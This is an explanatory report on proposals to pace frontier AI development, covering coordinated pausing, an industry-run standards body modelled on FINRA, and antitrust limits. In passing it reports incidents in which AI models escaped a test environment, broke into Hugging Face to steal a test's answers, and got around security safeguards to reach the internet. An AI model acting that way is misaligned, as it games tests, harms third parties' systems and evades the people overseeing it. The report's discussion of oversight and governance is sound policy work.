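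Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not believe it was "a genuine call to slow down". He saw "zero chance" of a slowdown, partly because he thought Elon Musk would never agree. Anthropic did not answer the magazine's questions about how a brake would work.

The idea gained support in July, after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment. The models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a hacking test they were taking. A week later, on 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers published a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop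 those tools. They did not ask any company to slow down yet (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

The signatories included people with power over research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists Amodei and four of his co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen, and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer and its head of safety and alignment also signed. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement.

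Comments that signatories posted beside their names show that they had agreed on little. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in, although the signatories had asked for the government's help in the statement. The signatures are good evidence that senior researchers were worried, but they don't commit any employer to a pause.

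### Amodei's plan

Amodei described the idea in more detail in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. He had thought calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because researchers could learn little about the dangers from the weak models of the time. He changed his mind about slowing down because AI was now speeding up its own development and because the Hugging Face break-in showed what a group of misaligned agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet's hardware and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. By pacing he meant giving companies enough time to make each model safe and outsiders enough time to confirm it, rather than halting training.

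He proposed three steps. Each frontier developer would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access that its own employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He said the steps need not happen strictly in this order.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei turned part of this into proposals for a law and announced some steps that Anthropic would take without one. The company postponed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. It also adopted an experimental 14-day wait between training any model that "advances the frontier" and using it in research to make later models more capable. Radar Digital reported in *Anthropic delays AI training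 and proposes speed limit* (2026) that he wanted the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

| Step | Whom it binds now | What it needs to bind everyone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Embedded outside evaluators | Anthropic, by its own promise; OpenAI has promised to match it | A law |
| Six-week delay to the next model's pre-training | Anthropic alone | Not proposed for others |
| 14-day wait before using a new model in capability research | Anthropic alone | A law, with a wait of 60 to 90 days |
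| Common standards and limits on the rate of progress | Nobody | Agreement between rivals, with government support for some talks |
| Risk assessments and mandatory outside testing | Nobody under federal law | A law |
| Blocking the training or deployment of models whose safety lags behind their capability | Nobody | A law |
| Coordination with China | Nobody | An agreement between governments |

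The voluntary wait is between a sixth and a quarter as long as the legal one would be, which gives some idea of how much restraint Anthropic thinks it can exercise alone. Neither essay contains a promise of the form "we will slow by this much if these companies do". They outline what such an agreement might cover, but nobody could accept the outline as it stands.

### How rivals replied

OpenAI was already considering a slowdown too. Altman said in July that the company had helped shape the wording of the employees' statement, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. He told reporters that he had discussed the "need" to slow development with White House officials. Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report, published the day before Amodei's September essay, that Altman had told staff OpenAI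 was open to slowing down alongside other leading developers.

Altman replied to the essay within a day. He agreed on the need to pace frontier development and said OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Musk posted only "Dario is right", which does not commit xAI to anything. Zuckerberg had already rejected the main idea in August, when he opposed any delay to American releases. Meta's chief scientist had signed the employees' statement by then, so his signature was a poor guide to what the company would accept.

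The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reported that Altman later took employees through three proposals the industry had discussed. OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on 30 November, hours after Amodei's second essay. In it, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a limit on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. The limit would rise as confidence in safety techniques grew, and a company would have to prove its safeguards before crossing each new threshold. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control over the future. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their next line: "This is a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make."

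They did not explain how anyone would enforce the limit. They argued that common standards would keep more careful companies from falling behind, but a company gets that protection only if it can count on its rivals to comply.

### What the companies have done

OpenAI and Anthropic have both slowed some of their work, though not as part of an agreement. Altman said the Hugging Face break-in forced OpenAI to pause its model training. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models again in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards to reach the internet. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, noted that both companies acknowledged a competitive disadvantage. Amodei said Anthropic's delay, unlike OpenAI's, was not a response to an incident.

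Anthropic's delay covers only pre-training. According to AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model’s pre-training from November to January* (2026), smaller research projects continue, and the company has moved more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work and begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei said a six-week delay was substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and that it would last longer if safety had not improved enough by January.

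ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. Share prices move for many reasons, particularly in a company's second week of trading, but investors did not seem to see the delay as a serious loss.

These pauses suggest that AI companies can show some restraint despite competition. They are weak evidence that the companies could keep to a joint slowdown, because each company chose when to pause, what to stop and when to start again. Rivals also don't learn from one voluntary pause when a company would pause again. Anthropic's delay also seems inconsistent with its reasoning in February.

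### Coordinated pausing, step by step

The clearest design for a joint stop is older than all of these proposals. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, proposed a scheme in which a dangerous result at one developer leads the others to stop as well:

1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
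3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work of their own.
4. Researchers analyse the dangerous capability and put safety precautions in place.
5. Developers resume the paused work only when they have met agreed safety thresholds.

After the July break-in, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved and restricted researchers' access to it. Under the scheme, OpenAI would also have notified its rivals, and they would have paused work on models with similar hacking ability. All the companies, including OpenAI, would have waited until they had adequate protection against the same behaviour. Amodei asked for part of this in September, when he wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it.

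Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme. In the weakest, developers pause voluntarily and only public pressure holds them to it. In another, they agree in advance to pause under certain conditions. In a stronger version, one auditor tests several developers' models, and the developers agree to pause if any of those models fails. In the fourth, the law requires both the tests and the pause. They thought the approach promising but saw practical and legal obstacles, above all the risk of breaking competition law.

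A company that joins such a scheme has to pause much more often. Suppose six developers each test two new models a year, and each model has an independent 5% chance of failing. A company that pauses only when its own models fail has about a 10% chance of pausing in a given year. If it also pauses when another developer's model fails, the chance is 46%. Companies that expect to pause this often will push for tests that are easy to pass.

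### Who decides when to stop

If each developer runs its own tests, the most thorough one is the most likely to find a danger that halts everyone, including itself, which gives it a reason to test less thoroughly. A company that is behind is instead tempted to report a failure, since that would also halt its faster rivals. A shared auditor would reduce both problems because no company would choose how its own model was tested.

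It matters who decides whether a developer has reached the point at which it promised to pause, because the people with the most information are often the people whose work would stop. OpenAI's safety policy, for example, has a "critical" risk level at which the company has promised to pause development until it can build better controls. Several outside experts told Fortune that the July incident may have reached that level, but by the end of July OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had.

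A numerical trigger would leave less room for judgement, but only if the number means the same thing at every company. OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. According to a TechCrunch report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), OpenAI's Pachocki conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not fully capture what models gain from reasoning before they answer. The figures OpenAI published came from its internal code, so outsiders could not check them. Testing every company's models on the same hidden texts would make perplexity easier to compare, but the measure would still miss some of the gains from reasoning.

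### How to tell whether a rival has stopped

A pause is hard to verify from outside because a company can stop one large training run and keep making progress through smaller experiments, as Anthropic's announcement allows. An agreement would therefore have to list the activities it covers, and someone would have to check them inside each company.

Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to this. Anthropic promised them desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish their findings. He acknowledged that however long the company's own reports are, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Outsiders with access to internal data can already measure some of what a pacing agreement would need. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving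 its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubted that these evaluators would be independent. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf pointed out that the government requires banks to have those supervisors and backs them with heavy fines. He expected the evaluators, who would earn much less than the staff around them, to apply for jobs at the company they were checking. He also quoted the writer SE Gyges, who objected that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it.

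These objections are serious if one company invites the evaluators in and can send them away. An agreement between rivals could deal with part of the problem by treating the removal of an evaluator as a breach that frees the others from their promises. The rivals would learn of the removal at once, even if they never learned what the evaluator had found. The agreement would not settle who pays the evaluators, and a company would still have to show its most valuable research to people who might later work for a competitor.

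### Developers in other countries

An agreement among American companies leaves out Chinese ones. Amodei estimated that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, and that lead limits how long American companies can slow down alone.

If American developers are nine months ahead and Chinese developers keep to their current pace, the Americans can delay reaching any given level of capability by at most nine months before the Chinese get there first. Spreading the slowdown over several years does not increase this total. In September, Amodei hoped that pacing might provide "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels. On his own estimate of the lead, an agreement limited to American companies could provide at most one year.

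Two things could add to that time. If Chinese developers depend on copying American models, they might slow down too, because they would have less to copy. Tighter export controls on advanced chips might also hold them back, and Amodei wants those controls alongside any talks with Beijing. But Anthropic argues elsewhere that democracies must lead in AI, and when a government is told it must stay ahead, both it and its rival will find it harder to trust an offer to slow down together.

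The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that a group of democracies cannot manage risks on this scale and proposes a UN General Assembly process on verification. A UN body could include the countries that Amodei's second step leaves out, but it would probably take years to set up, and the American companies have a lead of only months.

### Whether a freeze favours the leader

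If every company stops, the one with the best model keeps its lead and goes on selling. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) made this objection in June, calling it "pretty convenient" to ask competitors to pause while billions of dollars come in. Karpf made a broader objection in September. He believed Amodei's concern was sincere, but thought all his proposals benefited Anthropic, which was winning the race, and that the company would revise them if they got in its way. He also noted that Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public.

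The objection is correct for a freeze that stops everyone where they are. Suppose the leader is at 100 on a capability scale, a rival is at 90, and each normally gains 2 points a month. After a six-month freeze, they are still 10 points apart, and the leader has had six more months of sales as the best supplier.

A ceiling, by contrast, falls mostly on the leader. If nobody may go above 100, the leader has to stop while the rival catches up in five months, and then has to compete with an equally capable product. OpenAI's limit on superintelligence would work this way if it covered models used inside a company as well as those on sale. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier also falls mostly on the company in front. Anthropic gave up some of its own lead with its six-week delay and asked nothing of its rivals, so the delay is hard to explain as an attempt to freeze them in place.

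The conditions for crossing a threshold could still favor the leading company. If it has more safety staff and money than its rivals, it can probably prove its safeguards sooner, so a rule meant to make everyone wait might hold the others back for longer.

Amodei says a leading company can move the others towards better safety practices, though he concedes that leading also speeds up the field and that a company can set an example from second place. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic's own standards are far too low for its example to be worth the extra speed. If he is right, Anthropic could show that it means what it says by accepting a ceiling that lets its rivals catch up.

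## A standards body run by the industry

An agreement to slow down needs someone to set its thresholds, test models against them and deal with any company that breaks the rules. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning an organisation that might take on part of that work. They are basing it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokers.

A self-regulatory organisation has members, common standards, inspections and penalties, all of which a pledge usually lacks. Companies accept its rules when they join and can lose their membership if they break them. Its standards apply to every member alike, whereas the companies that signed the Seoul pledge each chose their own level of intolerable risk. Because it inspects its members, rivals do not have to rely on a company's own account of its compliance.

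Common standards and inspections might be enough if the companies are in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma only a penalty or a reward changes what they do.

### How FINRA works

FINRA oversees more than 3,000 brokerage firms. It writes rules on matters such as sales practices and record-keeping, examines the firms, registers their staff, and disciplines both firms and staff. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for financial markets, supervises FINRA.

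After the Supreme Court struck down the New Deal's industry codes in 1935, investment bankers set up a purely voluntary association to keep their own code going, but it had no legal power over anyone. In 1938 Congress passed the Maloney Act, which let such associations register with the SEC and discipline their members. FINRA's main predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), registered in 1939.

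Joining was voluntary under the law, but the association could forbid its members to give outsiders the discounts that dealers gave one another, so a firm that stayed out had to trade on the same terms as the general public. From the mid-1960s the SEC regulated the remaining outsiders directly. Congress ended that arrangement in 1983 and required nearly all brokers who deal with the public to join. As a result, a firm that FINRA expels today generally has to close its brokerage business.

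FINRA must file its rule changes with the SEC, which publishes them for comment and can take up to 240 days to decide on a contested one. The SEC can also amend FINRA's rules, hear appeals against its punishments and withdraw its registration. In 2024, in a case brought by Alpine Securities, a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

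Members fund FINRA through fees based on their revenue, trading and staff. To limit their influence, FINRA's rules require governors from outside the industry to outnumber those from within it.

### How well FINRA disciplines its members

FINRA punishes its members. In 2018, according to its own statistics, it brought 921 disciplinary actions, imposed about $61 million in fines, expelled 16 firms and barred 386 people from the industry. The expelled firms made up about 0.4% of its members. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, or about 6% of the company's revenue for the previous year.

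Those figures do not measure how much misconduct FINRA misses or fails to deter. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) covers about 1.2 million advisers registered between 2005 and 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, such as a regulator's sanction or a settled customer complaint, and a third of those were repeat offenders. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found new ones in the industry within a year. FINRA publishes these records in a searchable database, but that publicity alone did not drive offenders out. This is a bad sign for an AI standards body that would depend mainly on publicity, although large companies buying AI models probably check more carefully than people choosing a financial adviser.

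FINRA has also missed large frauds. Its own review in 2009 found that staff had received credible warnings about Allen Stanford's $7 billion fraud from several sources between 2003 and 2005, years before the scheme collapsed.

The NASD's worst failure was closer to what critics fear in AI. In 1996 the SEC found that the association had not acted on evidence that large Nasdaq dealers were cooperating to keep their profit margins wide. Those dealers had a lot of influence in the association. The SEC censured it and made it commit $100 million over five years to better enforcement and give outsiders a larger role in running it. Without SEC supervision, the NASD would have had little reason to reform, since some of its most powerful members were profiting from the problem.

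### From Hassabis's proposal to the companies' own plan

Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, proposed a similar body for AI in July 2026. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he argued that AI able to match the full range of human thinking was probably only a few years away. Developers would submit new models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for deception and for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology. Participation would be voluntary at first. Once the process had proved effective, models would have to pass it before being released in the United States.

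Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis has proposed a standards body funded by the industry, with independent technical experts on its board. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that the body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026), Hassabis hoped to launch it by the end of the year and had already discussed it with the White House, European officials and rival developers.

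Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that the Trump administration was working on a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. The plan aimed to satisfy both financial firms worried about AI hacking and AI companies frustrated by the government's improvised restrictions on individual models, and both groups would help set the standards. The article does not establish who would pay or which tests the regulator would require.

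Officials then circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation covering developers of state-of-the-art models. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* attributed this to two people who had seen a draft. Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, noted on 4 September that neither option was a government agency. Even so, the order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

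Two chief executives may have helped block the idea. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg advised President Trump against it. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, attributes the delay to public opposition from Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. It adds that the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

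The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported in September that the three companies had begun their discussions before Dario Amodei published his first essay on pacing. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that they were working together, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Chris Lehane said the work had been going on for several weeks and compared it to airlines cooperating on safety. He also saw no need for an antitrust waiver, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

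Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described a plan to launch the body "without government oversight" by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to 李, the working group considered people from both parties for senior posts, including former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice, Trump's former AI adviser Sriram Krishnan and Biden's former science adviser Arati Prabhakar. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs the evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. The group had not yet approached some of them.

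The authority does not appear to have opened by early December. The White House accord of 29 September has moved ahead separately. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the accord's message to the companies as "police yourselves". Meta and Nvidia signed it although their chief executives had opposed a new regulator, which suggests that they objected more to letting another body judge their safety work than to promising it.

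Stan reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force behind the accord. Clayton chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020 and knows FINRA well. The new authority would certify auditors, among other jobs, but it may not exist by the accord's deadline for hiring them, so the signatories will probably choose their first auditors without a common qualification.

### What the authority would do

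Under the plan, the authority would mainly support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, work out how companies should carry out their existing pledges, and certify auditors. The work on pledges could be more useful than it sounds, because a common threshold for the Seoul promise to stop would let companies tell when a rival had reached it.

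The working group had not decided whether the authority should run its own tests. CAISI, the federal office that already tests some models, may not have the resources for all the testing that frontier models need. Some members wanted the authority to run tests in addition to CAISI's, but had not worked out how to divide the work. The plan's enforcement powers were also undefined, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

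In a June policy paper, Google proposed a more official version, called a frontier AI regulatory organisation, or FARO. The federal government would supervise it, perhaps through the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department. A company would become a member by developing a frontier model. This would mean a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, until the organisation or a federal standards institute replaced that threshold with a test of dangerous abilities.

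| | FINRA | Google's FARO | Standards Authority for Frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal basis | Federal statute | Not specified | Agreement between companies |
| Who belongs | Nearly all brokers who deal with the public, by law | Developers of frontier models | Three founders; other membership undecided |
| Government supervisor | SEC | A federal agency, with a final veto | None |
| Board | Outsiders outnumber industry members | Mix of independent and industry members | Undecided |
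| Money | Fees from members | Industry | Not announced |
| Checks | Examines firms itself | Yearly outside audits; the developer attests before release | Outside tests; its own tests undecided |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | "Binding rules", but no listed penalties | Not set out |

Unlike FINRA, the companies' plan has no government supervisor and does not require developers to join. Google's paper clearly calls for government supervision but is less clear about whether membership would be mandatory. It says that developers "would become" members, yet Google's global affairs president describes the audits as voluntary.

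The paper's list of existing models also mixes bodies with very different powers. It says that organisations such as the American Medical Association and FINRA write binding rules for their members and enforce them. But a doctor can leave the association and go on treating patients, because state medical boards issue the licences, while a broker expelled from FINRA cannot simply go on working as a broker. The new authority, as planned, would be closer to the medical association.

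### When a member fails, leaves or never joins

Suppose a member's new model fails a test, and the authority tells the company to fix it before release, which would take a month and cost $50 million. If membership is worth $30 million to the company, because some customers prefer certified models and membership improves relations with officials, the company does better to leave and release the model. Threatening a $100 million fine would not change this if the company could also avoid the fine by leaving.

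A voluntary body can't impose rules that burden a member more than membership benefits it, because the member would leave. FINRA does not have this problem, since brokers need membership to stay in business.

The value of membership limits how strict the standards can be. If membership is worth $60 million to one company, $40 million to a second and $20 million to a third, a standard that costs each of them $30 million drives out the third. One that costs $50 million drives out the second as well. The founders would have to choose between a strict standard with few members and a weaker one that covers more of the industry.

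Members could make leaving more expensive. Each might deposit $100 million in advance and forfeit it for leaving without a year's notice or releasing a model that had failed the tests. The company in the example would then fix its model, because releasing it unfixed would save $50 million but cost $130 million in lost membership and deposit. Ordinary contract law could support such a deposit, within the limits of competition law. It would be hard to get companies to pay it, especially those that thought the tests too strict.

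A company would also lose more by leaving the authority if federal agencies bought only certified models, or if insurers charged more to cover uncertified ones. Under state law, California could fine a company that writes the authority's standards into its published safety framework and then breaks them. However, the maximum fine is small, and the company could later remove the standards from its framework.

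FINRA's procedures would be a poor fit for an AI model about to be released. FINRA mostly punishes firms after they have broken a rule, and a contested case with appeals can take years. An AI standards body would have to decide on a model within weeks, before release. If it only penalised a company afterwards, customers would already be using the model, and nobody could undo the release of an open-weight model.

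One departure could also lead to others. If Google left, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to follow rules that a major rival had escaped, and both might want the rules relaxed. Because the body would have only three founding members, losing one would matter far more than losing a member would to FINRA.

Some companies may never join. 李 reported that Meta and many developers of open-weight models were not expected to be in the first round of evaluations, though they might come under the standards if their models became capable enough. It is unclear how the standards would apply to a company that had not agreed to them. The authority could publish an assessment of a non-member's open-weight model after its release, but it could not make the company delay the release. It would also need the developer's permission to get early access to a closed model.

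The brokers denied outsiders trade discounts. The AI equivalent would be for Google, Microsoft and Amazon to refuse computing power to uncertified developers. That would strongly pressure them to join, but it would also let a few large companies decide who can compete with them, without an act of Congress like the one that backed the brokers' rule.

### Whether to start without the government

The main advantage of the companies' plan is that they can begin at once. Congress has not passed a law, and without one the stalled executive order probably could not have forced developers to join. Within a few months, the companies could agree on a common incident report or a qualification for auditors.

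Developers could also update the standards more easily. If an AI body had to follow the SEC's procedure, a contested rule could take about eight months to approve, which is longer than one American developer's usual lead over another. A private body can also pay market salaries, as Google points out. This matters because most people who can test frontier models work for the companies that build them.

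Officials can also misuse their power over companies, and the sudden order against Anthropic in June makes this a serious concern. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, favours independent standards and auditing over a regulator controlled by the White House. But the risk of misuse is a stronger argument for limits on officials, such as published rules and appeals to a court, than for having no supervisor. The SEC, which supervises FINRA, has to follow such rules.

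Critics, including Wheeler in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, want public authority behind the rules because the penalties are weak and because the founders would decide which models count as frontier models, what a dangerous result is and who may audit them. Smaller firms worry about being shut out, while the public worries that the founders might agree on standards all three already meet.

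Deciding which harms a standards body covers is also a form of power. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that Google's proposal reserves special oversight for threats such as cyberattacks and weapons, and leaves most other harms to existing law. A body with a narrow focus is probably better at testing for those threats, but legislators should not take its approval to mean that a model is safe in other respects.

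A new organisation could also make a law seem less urgent. According to 李, someone involved with the Frontier Model Forum said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by creating a new body that may not solve the problem. The Forum's delay in setting up its information exchange gives this view some support.

The most detailed design advice came before the companies dropped the federal supervisor from their plan. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published on 23 July, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy accepted that a body like FINRA reporting to the SEC could be a reasonable answer. Nguyen had been the NSA's chief AI officer, and Tabassi chief AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. They thought the harder problems lay in the details:

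- **Independence.** Companies that pay their own evaluators may get lenient ones, as happened when banks paid for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.
- **National security.** A body with early access to every developer's models would be a prime target for spies, and its findings might themselves be dangerous.
- **Legitimacy.** Allied governments may not accept an American body funded by industry as the judge of international standards.
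- **Access and talent.** Evaluators can test only what companies let them see, and companies employ much of the available expertise.
- **Measurement.** Existing tests quickly become too easy, and a certificate can go out of date when the developer changes the model.

Their first recommendation was to keep three tasks separate and fund each from a different source: writing safety specifications, building testing tools and evaluating models. No AI company should fund the specifications, but the industry could fund shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an existing engineering consortium.

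This is stricter than FINRA, which is funded by the members whose rules it writes. Being stricter makes sense in AI because each company could have more leverage over the budget. A single broker supplies a small share of FINRA's budget and cannot withdraw it without closing its brokerage business. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic split the new authority's costs equally, each could remove a third of the budget by leaving. Even an independent director would have to consider that risk before failing a model from one of the three.

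Starting as a private body also makes the security problem harder. The authority could not run the classified tests used under the June executive order unless the government gave its staff security clearances and shared the details of the tests, so it would need officials' cooperation even if they did not supervise it.

The authority could still start with incident forms and auditor qualifications, because companies gain from using the same ones and lose little if a rival does not. But before companies rely on it for thresholds that can delay a release, it needs money that the founders cannot withdraw and a penalty that a company cannot avoid by leaving when it fails to meet a threshold.

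## What competition law allows

Companies that set up a standards body or agree to slow down have to comply with competition law, which Americans call antitrust law. It treats jointly asking for a rule differently from jointly deciding to adopt one. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may together ask Congress for a law that makes every developer wait 60 days before using a new model in its research. If they instead agreed among themselves to the same wait, customers and the Justice Department could take them to court.

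### Asking for a rule together

Lawyers call the freedom to lobby jointly the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, after two Supreme Court cases. In Noerr (1961), a group of railroads had run a publicity campaign against the trucking industry, partly through organisations that only looked independent. The railroads wanted laws that would hurt truckers and helped persuade Pennsylvania's governor to veto a bill allowing heavier trucks. The Court held that antitrust law does not apply to joint efforts to influence legislation, even when the aim is to damage a competitor. In Pennington (1965), it applied the same rule to large coal companies and a miners' union that had pressed federal officials for a higher minimum wage, which smaller mines found hard to pay.

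AI developers can therefore write joint letters, draft bills and fund campaigns together, even if some of them support a rule because it burdens rivals. The protection does not cover sham lobbying, such as a string of baseless complaints that a company files only to tie up a competitor.

Companies lose the legal protection for joint lobbying if they use a boycott to put pressure on the government. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), about 100 lawyers who defended poor clients in Washington, D.C., stopped taking new cases until the city raised their pay. The city gave in, but the Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal. By the same reasoning, AI developers could not agree to withhold new models until Congress passed a safety law.

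Encouragement from officials does not make an agreement legal either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had propped up petrol prices argued that federal officials knew about and approved their programme, but the Court said this gave them no immunity. The case matters for AI because the White House reportedly told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves, and six developers signed its accord in September. An administration that asked for cooperation is unlikely to prosecute it, but customers and state attorneys general could still sue.

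### How courts judge an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". A plaintiff first has to show that the companies agreed on something. Companies that behave alike, each for its own reasons, have not broken section 1.

If there was an agreement, the court chooses between two main tests. Under the per se rule, the court finds the agreement illegal without considering any justification. This rule covers agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output, because these almost always harm customers. Under the rule of reason, the plaintiff must show that the agreement substantially harmed competition. The companies can then show that it also helped competition, and the plaintiff can reply that the companies could have achieved the same benefit in a less restrictive way. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate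 AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), the most detailed legal analysis of the subject, states that most American antitrust cases fall under the rule of reason.

Private plaintiffs who win an antitrust suit receive three times their losses, and any one of the companies that made the agreement may have to pay the whole sum. If an illegal slowdown made an AI subscription worth $2 a month less to 10 million customers for a year, they would lose $240 million and the companies would owe $720 million. That is far more than California's $1 million fines, so an AI company could risk more by agreeing with its rivals to be careful than by breaking its own safety promises. The Justice Department can also bring criminal charges, though it normally reserves them for plain cartels.

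An agreement to stop training or releasing models restricts output. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily condemn such restrictions per se. But the case concerned a limit on televised college football games, and the Court applied the rule of reason instead because teams cannot sell a football season without agreeing on some rules. It still struck down the limit because it raised prices and the NCAA could not show that it helped competition.

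AI developers can sell models without agreeing on anything with each other, so they would find it harder than the football association did to escape the per se rule. Courts also sometimes decline to apply the rule to kinds of agreement they have no experience with, and developers might argue that safety pauses are one of these. Even if that argument worked, they could still lose under the rule of reason, as the association did.

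Safety is a weak defence under either test. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" and added that exceptions for dangerous products would amount to repealing the act. Companies may defend an agreement by arguing that it makes competition work better, but not by arguing that competition is dangerous.

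A common safety test fits within this limit fairly easily, since it helps customers compare models. A joint pause is harder to defend because the main argument for it, that competition makes companies move too fast, is very close to the one the engineers made. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that a court might be more lenient with AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who were not customers. But this is a difference of degree, since a collapsing bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer.

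### From shared research to a joint stop

The legal risk rises with how much each company gives up its freedom to decide for itself.

| Activity | Likely test | Risk | What raises it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publishing safety research | None, because there is no agreement | Very low | Publishing the terms on which the company would slow down |
| Sharing threat data | Rule of reason | Low | Including prices, release dates or business plans |
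| Setting common test standards | Rule of reason | Low to moderate | Letting interested companies control the vote |
| Hiring one auditor whose findings trigger pauses | Uncertain | High | Making one company's failed test stop the others |
| Agreeing directly to stop | Probably per se | Highest | Nearly everything that makes the promise credible |

A company that publishes a paper on preventing jailbreaks has not made an agreement with its competitors, even if they all adopt the method. It has to be more careful with commitments that depend on what competitors do. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, can act against an invitation to collude even if nobody accepts. In 2006 it accused Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, of using a call with investors to offer its only rival an end to their price war, and Valassis settled.

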